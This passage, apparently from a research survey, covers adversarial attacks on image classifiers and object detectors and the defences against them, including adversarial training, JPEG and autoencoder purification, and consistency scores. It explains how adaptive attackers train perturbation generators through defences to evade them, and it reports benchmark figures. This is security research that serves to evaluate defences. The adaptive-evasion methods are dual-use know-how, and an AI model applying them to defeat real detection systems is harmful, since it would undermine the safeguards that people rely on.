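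Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, observed a similar failure on MNIST, with FGSM in place of a frozen generator. An FGSM attack of size 0.3 gave a classifier an error rate of 98.3%, and training on the altered digits reduced its error rate on such digits to 1.5%. But the attack worked again when the attacker computed new gradients on the retrained classifier. The classifier became moderately robust to new FGSM attacks only after 80 rounds of attack and retraining. A better defence against gradient attacks, which also penalised sensitivity to the input, was not as robust to perturbations from a trained network, so robustness to one type of attack may not carry over to the other.

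Adversarial training also protects detectors less well against types of perturbation that were not used in training. In the PBCAT experiments, a Faster R-CNN trained only on square patches had an average precision of 1.6 against adversarial clothing, compared with about 60 when trained with the full method. A DN-DETR trained only on faint perturbations scored 0.0 against the same clothing. *AdROD* (2026) also reports that adversarial training works when the test attacks match those in training, and that robustness declines when they differ.

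*AdROD* uses a second network to turn random noise into changes to the detector's weights, so the defender can run an ensemble of different detectors. A generator trained against one frozen detector would then have to transfer to the others. An attacker who has the second network could sample many detectors from it and train the generator against all of them.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker includes the defence in the attack. For a generator, this means running each altered image through the defence T during training, before it reaches the detector D:

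$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\|G_\theta(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\ell\big(D(T(x+G_\theta(x)))\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the generator's weights and ℓ is the fooling loss, such as Bose and Aarabi's hinge sum. If the defence flags attacked images instead of cleaning them, the attacker adds a penalty for being flagged.

The autoencoder is easy to include in training because gradients pass through it. JPEG is harder because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. A common solution is to round normally in the forward pass and treat rounding as the identity in the backward pass. The generator could then learn to use coarse patterns, which survive at quality 75 but might be more visible. The extra computation happens only during training, so attacking each new image is as fast as before. But if the defender later switches to a much lower quality, the attacker may have to retrain the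 generator, whereas a per-image attacker can adjust immediately.

Bose and Aarabi did not train their generator this way, so an attacker who did could probably push the 5% back down. The defences differ widely in how thoroughly their developers or others have tested them:

| Defence | Attacks tested | Generator included | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG on the face detector | Bose and Aarabi's generator | yes | no |
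| Autoencoder | Perlin noise | no | no |
| Consistency score | PGD | no | yes |
| Adversarial training, robust backbone | PGD | no | yes |
| PBCAT | patches and clothing | no | yes |

To evade the consistency-score defence, Chen and colleagues attacked the detector and the segmentation model together and rewarded the attack for making their outputs similar. This lowered the detector's mAP from 29.8 to 1.2 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 2.7. The average consistency score was 0.52, up from 0.1 when they attacked the detector alone. The defence's AUC fell as the weight on similarity rose, but it was still 0.95 at the highest reported weight. Their loss measured similarity on the raw proposals, while the defence compares the final boxes, so a loss closer to the actual score might evade the defence more often.

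Adaptive tests have overturned earlier claims. RobustDet adds a network that detects whether an image is adversarial and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. Its developers reported an average precision of 41.5 for an SSD detector under attack. The backbone study ran PGD on their released model with the same budget but smaller steps, and the score was 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. The added network recognised only large perturbations, so several small updates went undetected.

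Li, Zhu and colleagues subjected several defences against visible attacks to adaptive tests on a person detector. LGS and Jedi try to suppress suspicious areas of the image, and FNC smooths abnormal features inside the network. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5:

| Defence | Printed patch | Clothing, AdvTexture | Clothing, AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
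| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| FNC | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial training on faint perturbations | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Suppressing suspicious areas sometimes helped against patches but hardly at all against clothing. Adversarial training worked much better, even when the training used only faint perturbations.

Combining several weak defences may not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) put three detectors of adversarial images in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The attack lowered the highest of the three detection scores, and the combination was not significantly more secure than each detector alone, because images that fooled one often fooled the others. A generator could learn to lower the same score, but limited searches found no study that trains a generator through a defence to attack an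 object detector.
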